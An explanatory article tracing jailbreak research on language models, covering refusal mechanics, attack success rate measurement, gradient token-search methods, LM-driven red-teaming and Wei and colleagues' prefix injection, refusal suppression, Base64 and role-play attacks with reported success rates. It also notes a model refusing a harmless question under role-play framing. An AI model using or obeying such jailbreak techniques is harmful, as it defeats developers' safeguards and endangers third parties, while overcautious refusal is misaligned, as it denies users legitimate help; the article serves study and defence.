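# How jailbreak research on language models divided into suffix optimisation and automated attack loops

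## What a jailbreak is and how one is searched for

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT began sharing such inputs on social media soon after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and researchers later wrote programs that find them automatically. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to May 2026, collected 272 papers on attacks, defences, benchmarks and datasets.

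### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and at a high temperature it spreads over many tokens. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and computes new scores from the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

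In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of material. The two usual techniques are supervised fine-tuning on curated examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies steer the training (Peng, Chen and colleagues, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, 2024). Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that developers also train the same model to model language and follow instructions, and that these goals can conflict with safety.

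Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the scores, so that some replies become more likely than others. It does not add a rule that the software checks before answering. Suppose that after a forbidden request, the words that open a refusal have a probability of 0.97 and the word "Sure" has a probability of 0.01 (the numbers are invented). Rewording the request changes the model's context, which changes both probabilities. Many products also run separate filters on the user's message or the model's reply, and an attack has to get past those too.

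Models trained to refuse harmful requests do not always do so. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor GPT-3.5, a large reduction that still leaves some responses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues took 160 unaltered prompts from an earlier study and drew 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, a comparatively cautious model from Meta, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as compliance for 83% of the prompts, compared with 31% in the earlier study, which used one reply per prompt and a somewhat different judge. Many of the prompts were not really harmful (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), so the 83% is weak evidence of danger, but it does show how much a refusal can depend on which reply is sampled.

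### The definition and its edges

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack using two prompts. The first, P, asks for restricted behaviour, meaning something the model's safety training taught it to avoid. The attacker submits a modified version, P', instead, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. In their running example, P asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and P' might encode that question or surround it with further instructions. The attacker works through a chat window and cannot see the weights or alter the message history or the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation). The attacker can choose each P' based on earlier replies.

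They sort outcomes under three labels. "Good Bot" is a refusal of P', and "Bad Bot" is an on-topic response to P. "Unclear" covers the rest, such as when the model fails to understand P' or describes a bath bomb when the question was about a bomb. Accuracy is not scored, so a confident but useless answer counts as a success. This is reasonable for studying how refusal fails, but less so for estimating harm.

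The definition also requires P to be restricted. Wei and colleagues took 32 prompts from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. They also built a second set of 317 prompts, leaving out any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without modification.

A dispute in June 2026 was about this condition. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, and disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic had shown the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. According to her, Fable 5 refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code, and they then manually turned the output into scripts that tested the patches. In statements collected on the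 software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic called this a potential narrow jailbreak, but Moussouris said the model was working as intended. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, classifying this as a jailbreak depends on whether a repaired program is an on-topic response to the refused request and whether the developer had meant to restrict that request at all, neither of which is a technical question about the attack.

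### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often call jailbreaks "prompt injection", as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The two differ in who attacks and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something from the model that its developer has ruled out, and any harm usually falls on other people. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. For example, the user is the victim when they ask an assistant to compare kettles and a shop's web page contains a hidden line telling the assistant to recommend the shop's own kettle.

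The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction in different terms. It classes jailbreaks among "direct prompting attacks", which come from the primary user, and uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through text planted by a third party. The techniques can overlap, because planted text may contain a jailbreak that helps the third party's instructions override the developer's.

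Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do. Developers and academics do most of the published work. Some want only an example of a failure to repair, while others want a number for comparing models or attacks, which raises the measurement problems described below.

### An attack as a search

A person who writes a jailbreak by hand tries a wording, reads the reply and tries again. An automated attack does this with a program, which searches the possible versions of P' for one that works. Any such search can be described by what it varies, which signal guides it, what access it needs and what budget it uses.

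A token-level attack varies individual tokens, usually in a string attached to the request, and the result tends to be gibberish to a human reader. A prompt-level attack varies whole, readable messages. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens, far too many to try, so a token-level search needs strong guidance. Searching only readable messages is a much smaller task because they are a tiny fraction of all strings, but a program needs some way to write them, and a second language model is the obvious candidate.

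Gradients give an attacker the most detailed guidance. A gradient is calculated backwards through the model and measures how small changes in the input would raise or lower some quantity. The attacker picks a quantity associated with compliance, often the probability that the reply opens with a word such as "Sure", and uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to test. Output probabilities are a weaker guide. The attacker makes a change and keeps it if the probability of the desired opening goes up. An attacker who sees only the text of replies can use a judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model, to decide whether each attack worked. Each verdict requires a complete reply and may be only a yes or a no, although a language model can also give a score or a reason.

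The access an attacker needs depends on the signal that guides the search. Gradients require white-box access, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and run computations on them. A judge's verdict requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Hong and colleagues classify attacks that use output probabilities as "grey-box", between the two, since some services reveal those probabilities and many do not. White-box methods can also be used against models whose weights are not public, because an attack found on one model may also succeed on another, an effect called transfer. NIST notes that transfer makes it practical to develop attacks on closed models using openly released ones. An attacker who relies on transfer needs no gradients from the target, but the attack may fail there.

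The budget is the resources a search uses. A gradient method mainly uses optimisation steps on the attacker's own hardware, while a black-box method mainly uses queries to the target, which cost money and may attract the provider's attention. Calls to an assisting model or a judge also count towards the budget. There is no obvious way to compare a budget of five hundred steps with one of five hundred queries.

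### Attack success rate

Nearly every paper in the field reports an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful within a stated budget. As Chouldechova and colleagues stress, the rate is calculated per request, not per attempt, so an attacker who fails nineteen times on a request and succeeds on the twentieth can score a full success.

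An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone tests an attack on 100 requests, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. With one attempt per request, the expected success rate is 10%. With ten independent attempts per request, where one success is enough, it rises to 1 − (1 − 0.1)^10, or about 65%. These figures assume a perfect judge. Suppose two fallible judges score the replies instead. The strict judge misses 40% of real successes but never counts a failure as a success. The lenient judge catches every real success but also counts 20% of failures as successes, perhaps because it treats any reply without an apology as compliance.

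| Judge | One attempt per request | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 65% |
| Strict | 6% | 46% |
| Lenient | 28% | 96% |

All six cells use the same attack and target. The lenient judge also makes more errors as the number of attempts grows, since each attempt is another chance for a false alarm.

The example assumes that all requests are equally hard. If half of them had a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other half had no chance, the one-attempt rate would still be 10%, but the best-of-ten rate would be only about 45%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns against applying the formula to an average for this reason, and adds that attacks which adapt to earlier replies may not fit the formula's assumptions.

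Published comparisons have had the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which a method that varies the target's sampling settings scored 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for a well-known suffix attack. The first method drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the suffix attack ran 500 steps of optimisation and then drew a single reply. The two scores do not measure the same thing, because a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time.

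Judges differ as widely in practice as they do in the table. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the real successes, with some false alarms, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison, because it may overcount successes for one system and undercount them for another. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems are equally vulnerable, each giving way half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. They also suspect that nonsense suffixes draw more muddled replies, which some judges mistake for successes. If so, comparisons with prompt-level attacks could unfairly favour token-level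 attacks.

A low success rate may not mean that a model resisted the attack. Hong and colleagues ran the same black-box attacks on eleven models. In 20.3% of cases, the models with open weights answered the original harmful request but failed to produce a harmful answer after an attack had rewritten it, compared with 4.2% for the closed models. In some of these cases, the rewritten request was too hard for the model to follow. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that model size, the system prompt and the choice of attacking model can also affect the rate. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the target, the requests, the judge and the budget used.

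From July 2023, one line of research optimised a suffix added to the prompt. It used gradients to guide changes to the suffix's tokens, so it needed the weights of some model, though not necessarily the target's. From late 2023, another line used automated attack loops, which needed only black-box access to the target. In these loops, a second language model rewrote the whole message after each attempt, guided by a judge's verdict on the target's reply.

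## Hand-written prompts and earlier automated attacks, to June 2023

Both automated methods grew out of earlier work, most of it unrelated to getting past a refusal. From 2017, researchers used gradients to choose changes to text, at first to fool classifiers and later to write useful prompts. In 2022, a team based mainly at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another. The people who jailbroke ChatGPT the following winter wrote their prompts by hand.

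### Why text is harder to optimise than images

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a neural network to make a mistake. Much of the early research was on image recognition, where attacks are easy because pixels are numbers. The attacker can calculate how the model's error changes with each pixel (the gradient), shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. Each step produces another valid image, and because the steps are small, the gradient predicts their effect well.

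A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an attacker can calculate gradients for embeddings too. However, only a limited set of embeddings correspond to real tokens. If the attacker shifts the embedding for "kettle" slightly, the result matches no token, and nobody can type it into a chat window. The attacker can replace "kettle" with "harbour", but that is a large change, and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it may predict the effect of the swap badly.

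Judging whether two texts are close is also difficult. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They also note that attacks on image models could consistently reduce accuracy to zero, while a leading text attack still left a news classifier with 10.6% accuracy.

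### Swapping characters and tokens

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose among swaps that were actually possible. Their main target was a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. For each position in the text, the gradient gives one number per character of the alphabet, and the estimated effect of replacing character a with character b is the difference between two of them:

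estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

J is the loss, a measure of the classifier's error. Suppose the derivative of J is 0.2 for the current letter, 1.4 for "p" and −0.3 for "q". Swapping in "p" should then raise the loss by 1.2, and swapping in "q" should lower it by 0.5. One forward and one backward run of the model give these estimates for every character at every position. Testing each swap directly in a 200-character article, with a 70-character alphabet, would take 13,800 forward runs.

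HotFlip combined several changes using a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each step. It could change up to 10% of an article's characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles even when success required a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the classifier's label for an article from world news to science and technology. The changes barely affected human readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted an efficient way to generate such examples for training. Training on them cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and slightly reduced the classifier's errors on unaltered articles.

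HotFlip altered a particular text, whereas Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output when attached to any input. Their search starts from a repeated filler word such as "the". It averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, uses it to shortlist replacement tokens for each position, and keeps the sequences that work best when tested on the model. Placing three unrelated words before positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

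Researchers also used the triggers to study models. In one test, a classifier had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first. Among pairs where it did follow, adding one negative word to the second sentence made the classifier label 99.43% as contradictions. That word had the strongest statistical association with the "contradiction" label in the dataset, so the classifier had apparently learned a shortcut from the way people wrote the examples.

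Wallace and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, is the closest to the later suffix attacks. They searched for six tokens that would raise the probability of about thirty racist statements they had written. With the tokens they found, 63 of 100 sampled continuations contained an explicitly racist statement. The same tokens produced such statements 58% of the time on a larger version of GPT-2 that the search had not used, an early case of transfer between language models. However, GPT-2 had no safety training, so the attack did not have to overcome refusals.

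A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search for a benign purpose, finding out what a model had learned in pretraining without training it further. To test for sentiment analysis, the researchers added trigger tokens and a blank to a film review and checked whether the model filled the blank with a word associated with the right answer. At each step, the search uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens for one position, then runs the model once with each to find the true probability of such a word, because the gradient predicts the effect of large jumps poorly.

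With RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, AutoPrompt classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote. Its best prompt put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. The suffix attack of July 2023 reused AutoPrompt's two-stage search but changed how it chose which position to alter.

### Optimising something continuous instead

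Another solution is to optimise numbers and turn them into tokens later. Guo and colleagues' method, GBDA, keeps a table of scores with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. It adds random noise to the scores in each row and converts them into weights with the same formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. At each position, the target model then receives a weighted average of token embeddings, such as 0.7 of the embedding for "good" plus 0.3 of the embedding for "fine". A small change in the scores changes this average only slightly, so ordinary gradient descent works. GBDA also penalises text that strays from the original meaning or to which a language model assigns low probability.

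At the end, the program draws real tokens using the scores. A particular draw may fail to fool the model even if the mixture does, so GBDA may need several attempts. Guo and colleagues used it to attack text classifiers, cutting the accuracy of one built on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5% on news articles. Text drawn from the same table also fooled models that the optimisation had not used.

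*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, February 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that keeps both a continuous prompt and a readable one. PEZ rounds each embedding in the continuous prompt to the nearest real token, calculates the gradient for the rounded version, and applies the resulting change to the continuous version. Small changes can therefore add up over many steps until the nearest token is a different one, whereas they could be lost at each rounding if PEZ kept only the rounded prompt. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. They also thought AutoPrompt needed too much computation, because it runs the model again for every candidate at every position.

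Wen and colleagues designed PEZ mainly to find prompts for image generators and text classifiers. Given a picture, it searched for words that would make a generator produce a similar one. Its eight-token prompts did nearly as well as prompts of about 77 tokens from a tool that drew on a large bank of artists' names and stock phrases. On one set of images, PEZ scored 0.697 for similarity and the other tool scored 0.707. The PEZ prompts mixed gibberish with recognisable words, such as "campfire" for a picture of a campfire.

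ARCA, the algorithm in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), went back to swapping tokens one position at a time. It varied the model's output as well as the prompt. Whoever is auditing the model supplies a score, φ, for the kind of prompt and output they want to find, and ARCA searches for a pair that maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where x is the prompt, o is the output and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours outputs that the model is likely to produce from that prompt. The search succeeds when the model really does produce o from x and φ is above a threshold. An auditor can therefore look for a type of failure without knowing in advance what either text will say. According to Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, the technique got models to output the names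 of US senators, and toxic words after the names of particular people.

### One language model testing another

Gradient searches usually produced text that no ordinary user would type. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to find failures that users might encounter, so in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* they had a language model write readable questions.

The target was a chatbot made by giving Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a written prompt describing how it should behave. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, estimated whether each of the chatbot's answers was offensive. None of this needed gradients from the chatbot. The basic method prompted Gopher to continue a list of questions to ask someone, with no instruction to be provocative. It produced half a million different questions,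 of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

The researchers then used these failures to produce more. One method put successful questions into the prompt as examples, and another fine-tuned the question-writer on them. A third used reinforcement learning, which adjusted the question-writer's weights to make high scores from the classifier more likely. In its most aggressive setting, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because training had favoured questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original question-writer kept the questions more varied but made them less effective.

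With that stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as difficult as ones written by paid human adversaries in an earlier dataset. The two sets of questions exposed different problems. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues found most associated with offensive replies in their tests, 37 did not appear in the human dataset. The same approach also found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data, and others that gave out real people's phone numbers. The counts of offensive replies depend on the classifier, which the researchers warned could be biased or wrong.

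This setup has an attacker, a target and a judge, but it is not quite the attack loop that appeared in late 2023. In the basic method, Gopher wrote its questions without seeing any replies. Reinforcement learning used the score of each reply to make the question-writer better on average, not to revise a particular failed prompt in light of the chatbot's answer. The researchers also generated whole conversations, in which Gopher saw the chatbot's earlier replies before writing its next message, and offensive replies became more common as these conversations went on. Even then, Gopher was not told whether its last attempt had worked, and it had no particular request to get answered, since any offensive reply counted.

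Perez and colleagues warned that outsiders could use their method against commercial language models, with other language models carrying out the attacks automatically and on a large scale.

Later the same year, the AI company Anthropic published a much larger study of attacks by people, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It released 38,961 of these attacks, on models of three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The study compared plain language models with three kinds meant to be safer: models given only a prompt asking for good behaviour, models that chose the best of several replies, and models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew.

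The 38,961 attacks are far fewer than the half a million generated questions, but a person can read a reply, guess why an attempt failed and try something else. Ganguli and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that safety training helped against people attacking by hand, but it does not show how well the same training would have worked against a program searching through strings that no person would write.

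### Prompts that users shared

From November 2022, the public could experiment on a safety-trained model, ChatGPT. Users posted prompts that bypassed its safety training, and others copied these prompts and adapted them when they stopped working.

In many of these prompts, the user asked the model to role-play, either as a character with no restrictions or in a fictional scene where the forbidden answer would be a line of dialogue. Carlini and colleagues mention one that cast the model as a racist film actor. Other prompts relied on a pretext. In an early example, the user claimed to be a researcher studying harmful language and asked ChatGPT for test cases of what a model should not say. Some users told the model that it was running in a special mode where its usual rules did not apply. People could see that such prompts worked and share them without knowing why they did. Two proposed explanations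 were published in July 2023.

From early 2023, the website jailbreakchat.com collected jailbreak prompts and let visitors vote on them. This made successful prompts easy to find for users and for researchers who wanted to test them. However, votes are a poor measure of success because voters may be judging different models, requests or versions of a prompt.

Shen, Chen and colleagues measured the prompts more systematically in *"Do Anything Now"*, first released in 2023 and later extended. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had appeared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and tested prompts on six models with questions from 13 forbidden areas. The five most effective prompts had attack success rates of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That rate does not describe a typical prompt, but an attacker can simply copy the best one, and the oldest of the five had stayed online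 for more than 240 days.

### Trying the text optimisers on a chat model

By mid-2023, people could get past safety training with ordinary sentences, and gradient methods could control models without safety training. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the gradient methods would also work on a safety-trained chat model. They tried ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2, LLaMA (which they describe as trained to chat but not for safety), and Vicuna (a version of LLaMA with safety training). Each attack could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message and had to make the model produce a chosen toxic word or short phrase.

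The attack optimised only for a harmful opening to the reply, because the researchers found that a model that began with harmful text would usually continue. This also reduced the computation, since scoring a candidate took only one forward run of the model. The table gives the success rates with the added tokens placed before or after the user's question.

| Model | ARCA, before | GBDA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, after |
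|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

With the tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and only 8% of the time on Vicuna, but this gap may not mean that Vicuna was well protected. ARCA also failed almost completely on LLaMA when the tokens came before the question. LLaMA had no safety training, so something else evidently caused that failure.

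The chat format was part of the trouble. In ARCA's original tests, the attacker controlled the text right before the model's output. A chat application inserts its own marker there to open the model's turn, and the attacker cannot change it. The added tokens therefore had to affect the reply from further away, a setting neither method was designed for.

To tell whether an attack failed because the model was strong or because the attack was weak, Carlini and colleagues built tests that they knew had a solution. They took a piece of text that GPT-2 nearly always continued in the same way. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost always "Obama", but if an open bracket comes just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. They used brute force to find preceding strings that produced a rare continuation, with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested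 whether ARCA and GBDA could find any string that did the same.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. Allowing ten times as many tokens raised the figures only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Every test had a known answer, so each failure meant that the attack had missed a solution that existed. The results show that ARCA and GBDA could easily have missed a weakness in Vicuna, though they do not show that it had one, because the tests used GPT-2 and harmless target words.

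The researchers then attacked models that accept images as well as text, where they could use the older and easier methods. Starting from an image of random pixels, they adjusted it for up to 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin its reply with harmful text. This worked every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's developers had connected an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights, so the image attacks succeeded against the same language model that had resisted nearly all of the text attacks.

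Carlini and colleagues concluded that some inputs to the language model's internal layers still led to harmful output after safety training. They conjectured that a better text optimiser might find strings of ordinary tokens with the same effect. They called this a conjecture because an image can produce embeddings that match no token, so a harmful set of embeddings might have no equivalent in text. Adding images may also have created a weakness that the text-only model did not have. By June 2023, nobody had published an optimiser strong enough to settle the question.

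## July 2023: two explanations of why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, released in July 2023 and later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, is that a jailbreak sets a model's safety goal against its other goals, such as following instructions. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a jailbreak puts a request in a form that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues used both hypotheses to guide the design of new attacks, then altered some of the attacks to check whether they worked for the proposed reasons.

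### Competing objectives

A chat model's safety goal seldom conflicts with its other goals in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. To refuse such a prompt, the model would have to give a reply that the rest of its training strongly discouraged.

In a prefix injection attack, the attacker asks a restricted question and tells the model to begin its reply with a particular sentence, such as an eager agreement to help. Wei and colleagues think this works in two steps. The instruction about the first sentence is harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence. In pretraining text, a writer who has just agreed eagerly rarely goes on to refuse, so an answer becomes the likeliest continuation. The chance of getting an answer by this route is a product of two probabilities:

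p(opening, then answer) = p(opening | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, opening)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers a question 1% of the time when asked directly. An attack also asks it to begin its reply with a particular opening. If the model writes that opening 60% of the time, and then continues to an answer 80% of the time, the attack gets an answer 48% of the time. Safety training could stop the attack at either step. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had optimised only for a harmful opening, relying on the model to continue from it to an answer.

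Refusal suppression also targets the first few words of the reply, by adding rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and a list of words common in refusals. A model that follows these rules is less likely to produce the tokens that usually open a refusal. Once it has begun an answer, pretraining favours continuing over an abrupt change of direction. A related attack, style injection, restricts the style of the reply, for example to short words only. Models usually refuse in formal, professional language, which is hard to produce under such a rule.

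Wei and colleagues give the same explanation for many of the role-play prompts that users had shared. These prompts give dense instructions about a character and ask the model to start its lines with the character's name, which acts as an injected opening. One popular prompt asks the model to rant about the request first and then dismiss the rant with a stock sentence, so that the reply continues after the objection.

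### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training never exercised. The model may answer a request that depends on one of these abilities because it understands the request but has not learned to refuse requests of that kind.

The main example uses Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which turns "kettle" into "a2V0dGxl". Wei and colleagues think large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, and that safety training probably contains no instructions written in it. A model might then follow an encoded request that it would refuse in English.

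An attacker can also disguise a request by using Morse code or Pig Latin, replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, translating the request into another language, or splitting sensitive words into pieces for the model to join. Wei and colleagues also tried exploiting mismatched generalisation without a disguise, by burying the request among unrelated tasks, asking for an unusual output format, or asking for an article in the style of a particular website.

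### Testing the two hypotheses

The researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The methods included a control that sent each request unchanged, four popular prompts from jailbreakchat.com, and altered versions of some attacks. The researchers first tried the methods on the 32 requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing. They set the temperature to 0 and labelled the replies by hand because many were encoded or garbled. They also put a harmless question through every attack to see whether the model could still understand and answer it.

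The altered versions were ablations, tests that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. For prefix injection, the researchers replaced the eager opening with "Hello!". For refusal suppression, they inverted the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers. For Base64, they encoded only the request or only the reply. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that drew an on-topic, harmful answer.

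| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Prefix injection | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Same, with a neutral opening | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Same, with the rules inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base64 request and reply | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Base64 request only | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
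| Base64 reply only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The refusal suppression result is the clearest. Both versions of the prompt give the model a list of rules about apologies and disclaimers, so the list alone cannot explain the attack's success. The content of the rules must matter, as the competing objectives explanation predicts.

The prefix injection result on GPT-4 is weaker than it looks from the rates, because 0.22 represents only seven successful requests and 0.06 only two. If the two openings were equally effective, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). The evidence from GPT-3.5 Turbo is stronger, with nine successes against one. Claude v1.3 refused every request with either opening, so its results cannot show whether the wording matters.

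The Base64 results fit mismatched generalisation less well. If encoded requests succeed because the model never learned to refuse them, encoding the request should be enough. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded three times out of 32, compared with once for the unchanged requests and eleven times when the reply was in Base64 too. In one published example of a request-only encoding, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded question in plain English and then refused it. Wei and colleagues infer that what a model has already written in its reply affects whether it refuses, and note that prefix injection exploits the same property. Their main example of mismatched generalisation therefore seems to depend partly on the mechanism they proposed for competing objectives.

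Another result suggests that the source of an instruction matters. One role-play prompt from jailbreakchat.com failed on all 32 requests when the researchers sent it to GPT-4 as a user's message, but succeeded on 53% when they put the same instructions in the system prompt. Their definition of a jailbreak attack excludes changes to the system prompt, so they included this test only for comparison.

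### Combining the attacks

The simple attacks each succeeded on fewer than half of the requests on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, except for a few that already mixed several techniques. Wei and colleagues then combined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64, which succeeded on 56% of the requests on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude v1.3. Adding style rules raised the rates to 69% and 84%. A third combination, which also asked for website content and imposed formatting constraints, reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude v1.3.

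The researchers tested the three strongest attacks on the second set of 317 requests, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The third attack was a role-play prompt from jailbreakchat.com.

| Attack | GPT-4, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination with website content | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
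| Combination with style rules | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Role-play prompt | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The attacks succeeded at least as often on the larger set, apart from a one-point fall in one case, so the high rates did not come from tuning prompts to the original 32 requests. However, the two sets are not fully independent, because GPT-4 wrote the larger one after seeing those 32 requests as examples.

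For all three models, each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one method. That result allows up to 28 attempts per request, but the number of attempts does not explain most of the result on GPT-4, where one combination alone succeeded on 30 of the 32. On the larger set, the researchers tried only the top three attacks, and at least one worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

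Wei and colleagues did not score the quality of the answers, though many seemed to them informative and accurate. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, scored answers on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing they were. They tested 37 jailbreak methods, and most scored much lower than the papers introducing them had reported. Choosing the best method for each request still gave an average score of 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, although the methods included newer attacks written by language models.

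To find out why the scores were low, Souly and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model its developers had trained not to refuse. Dolphin would answer anyway, so differences between methods had to come from how well it could answer. The methods that best got past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and unusual encodings appeared to be particularly damaging. An encoded request can therefore get past safety training but still produce little that an attacker could use.

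### Claude's training against role play

The role-play prompts that worked on GPT-4 mostly failed on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues report a success rate of 0% for all such attacks and cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. However, their detailed results show that the prompt that first asked for a rant succeeded on three of the 32 requests (9%). The other three popular prompts failed every time on Claude v1.3, although two of them succeeded on more than half of the requests on GPT-4.

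This is good evidence that developers can nearly eliminate a familiar type of attack. However, under two of the four popular prompts, Claude v1.3 also failed to answer the harmless control question, whose answer was "unicorn". The training had apparently taught it to refuse the role-play framing whether or not the request inside was harmful.

The protection did not extend to other types of attack. Burying a request among unrelated tasks succeeded 47% of the time on Claude v1.3, slightly more often than on GPT-4. Two of the three combinations also succeeded more often on Claude. Wei and colleagues concluded that training against particular attacks is insufficient, because an attacker can switch to a different one.

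### Would larger models be safer?

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger, and training them on more data, would not by itself fix either problem. For competing objectives, their argument starts from the way OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an earlier model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, that training maximises

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

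The reward is higher for replies that people prefer, which can include refusals. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. β and γ set the weights of these two terms. Even safety training therefore trades safety against the model's older objectives. Training a larger model with the same formula involves the same trade-off.

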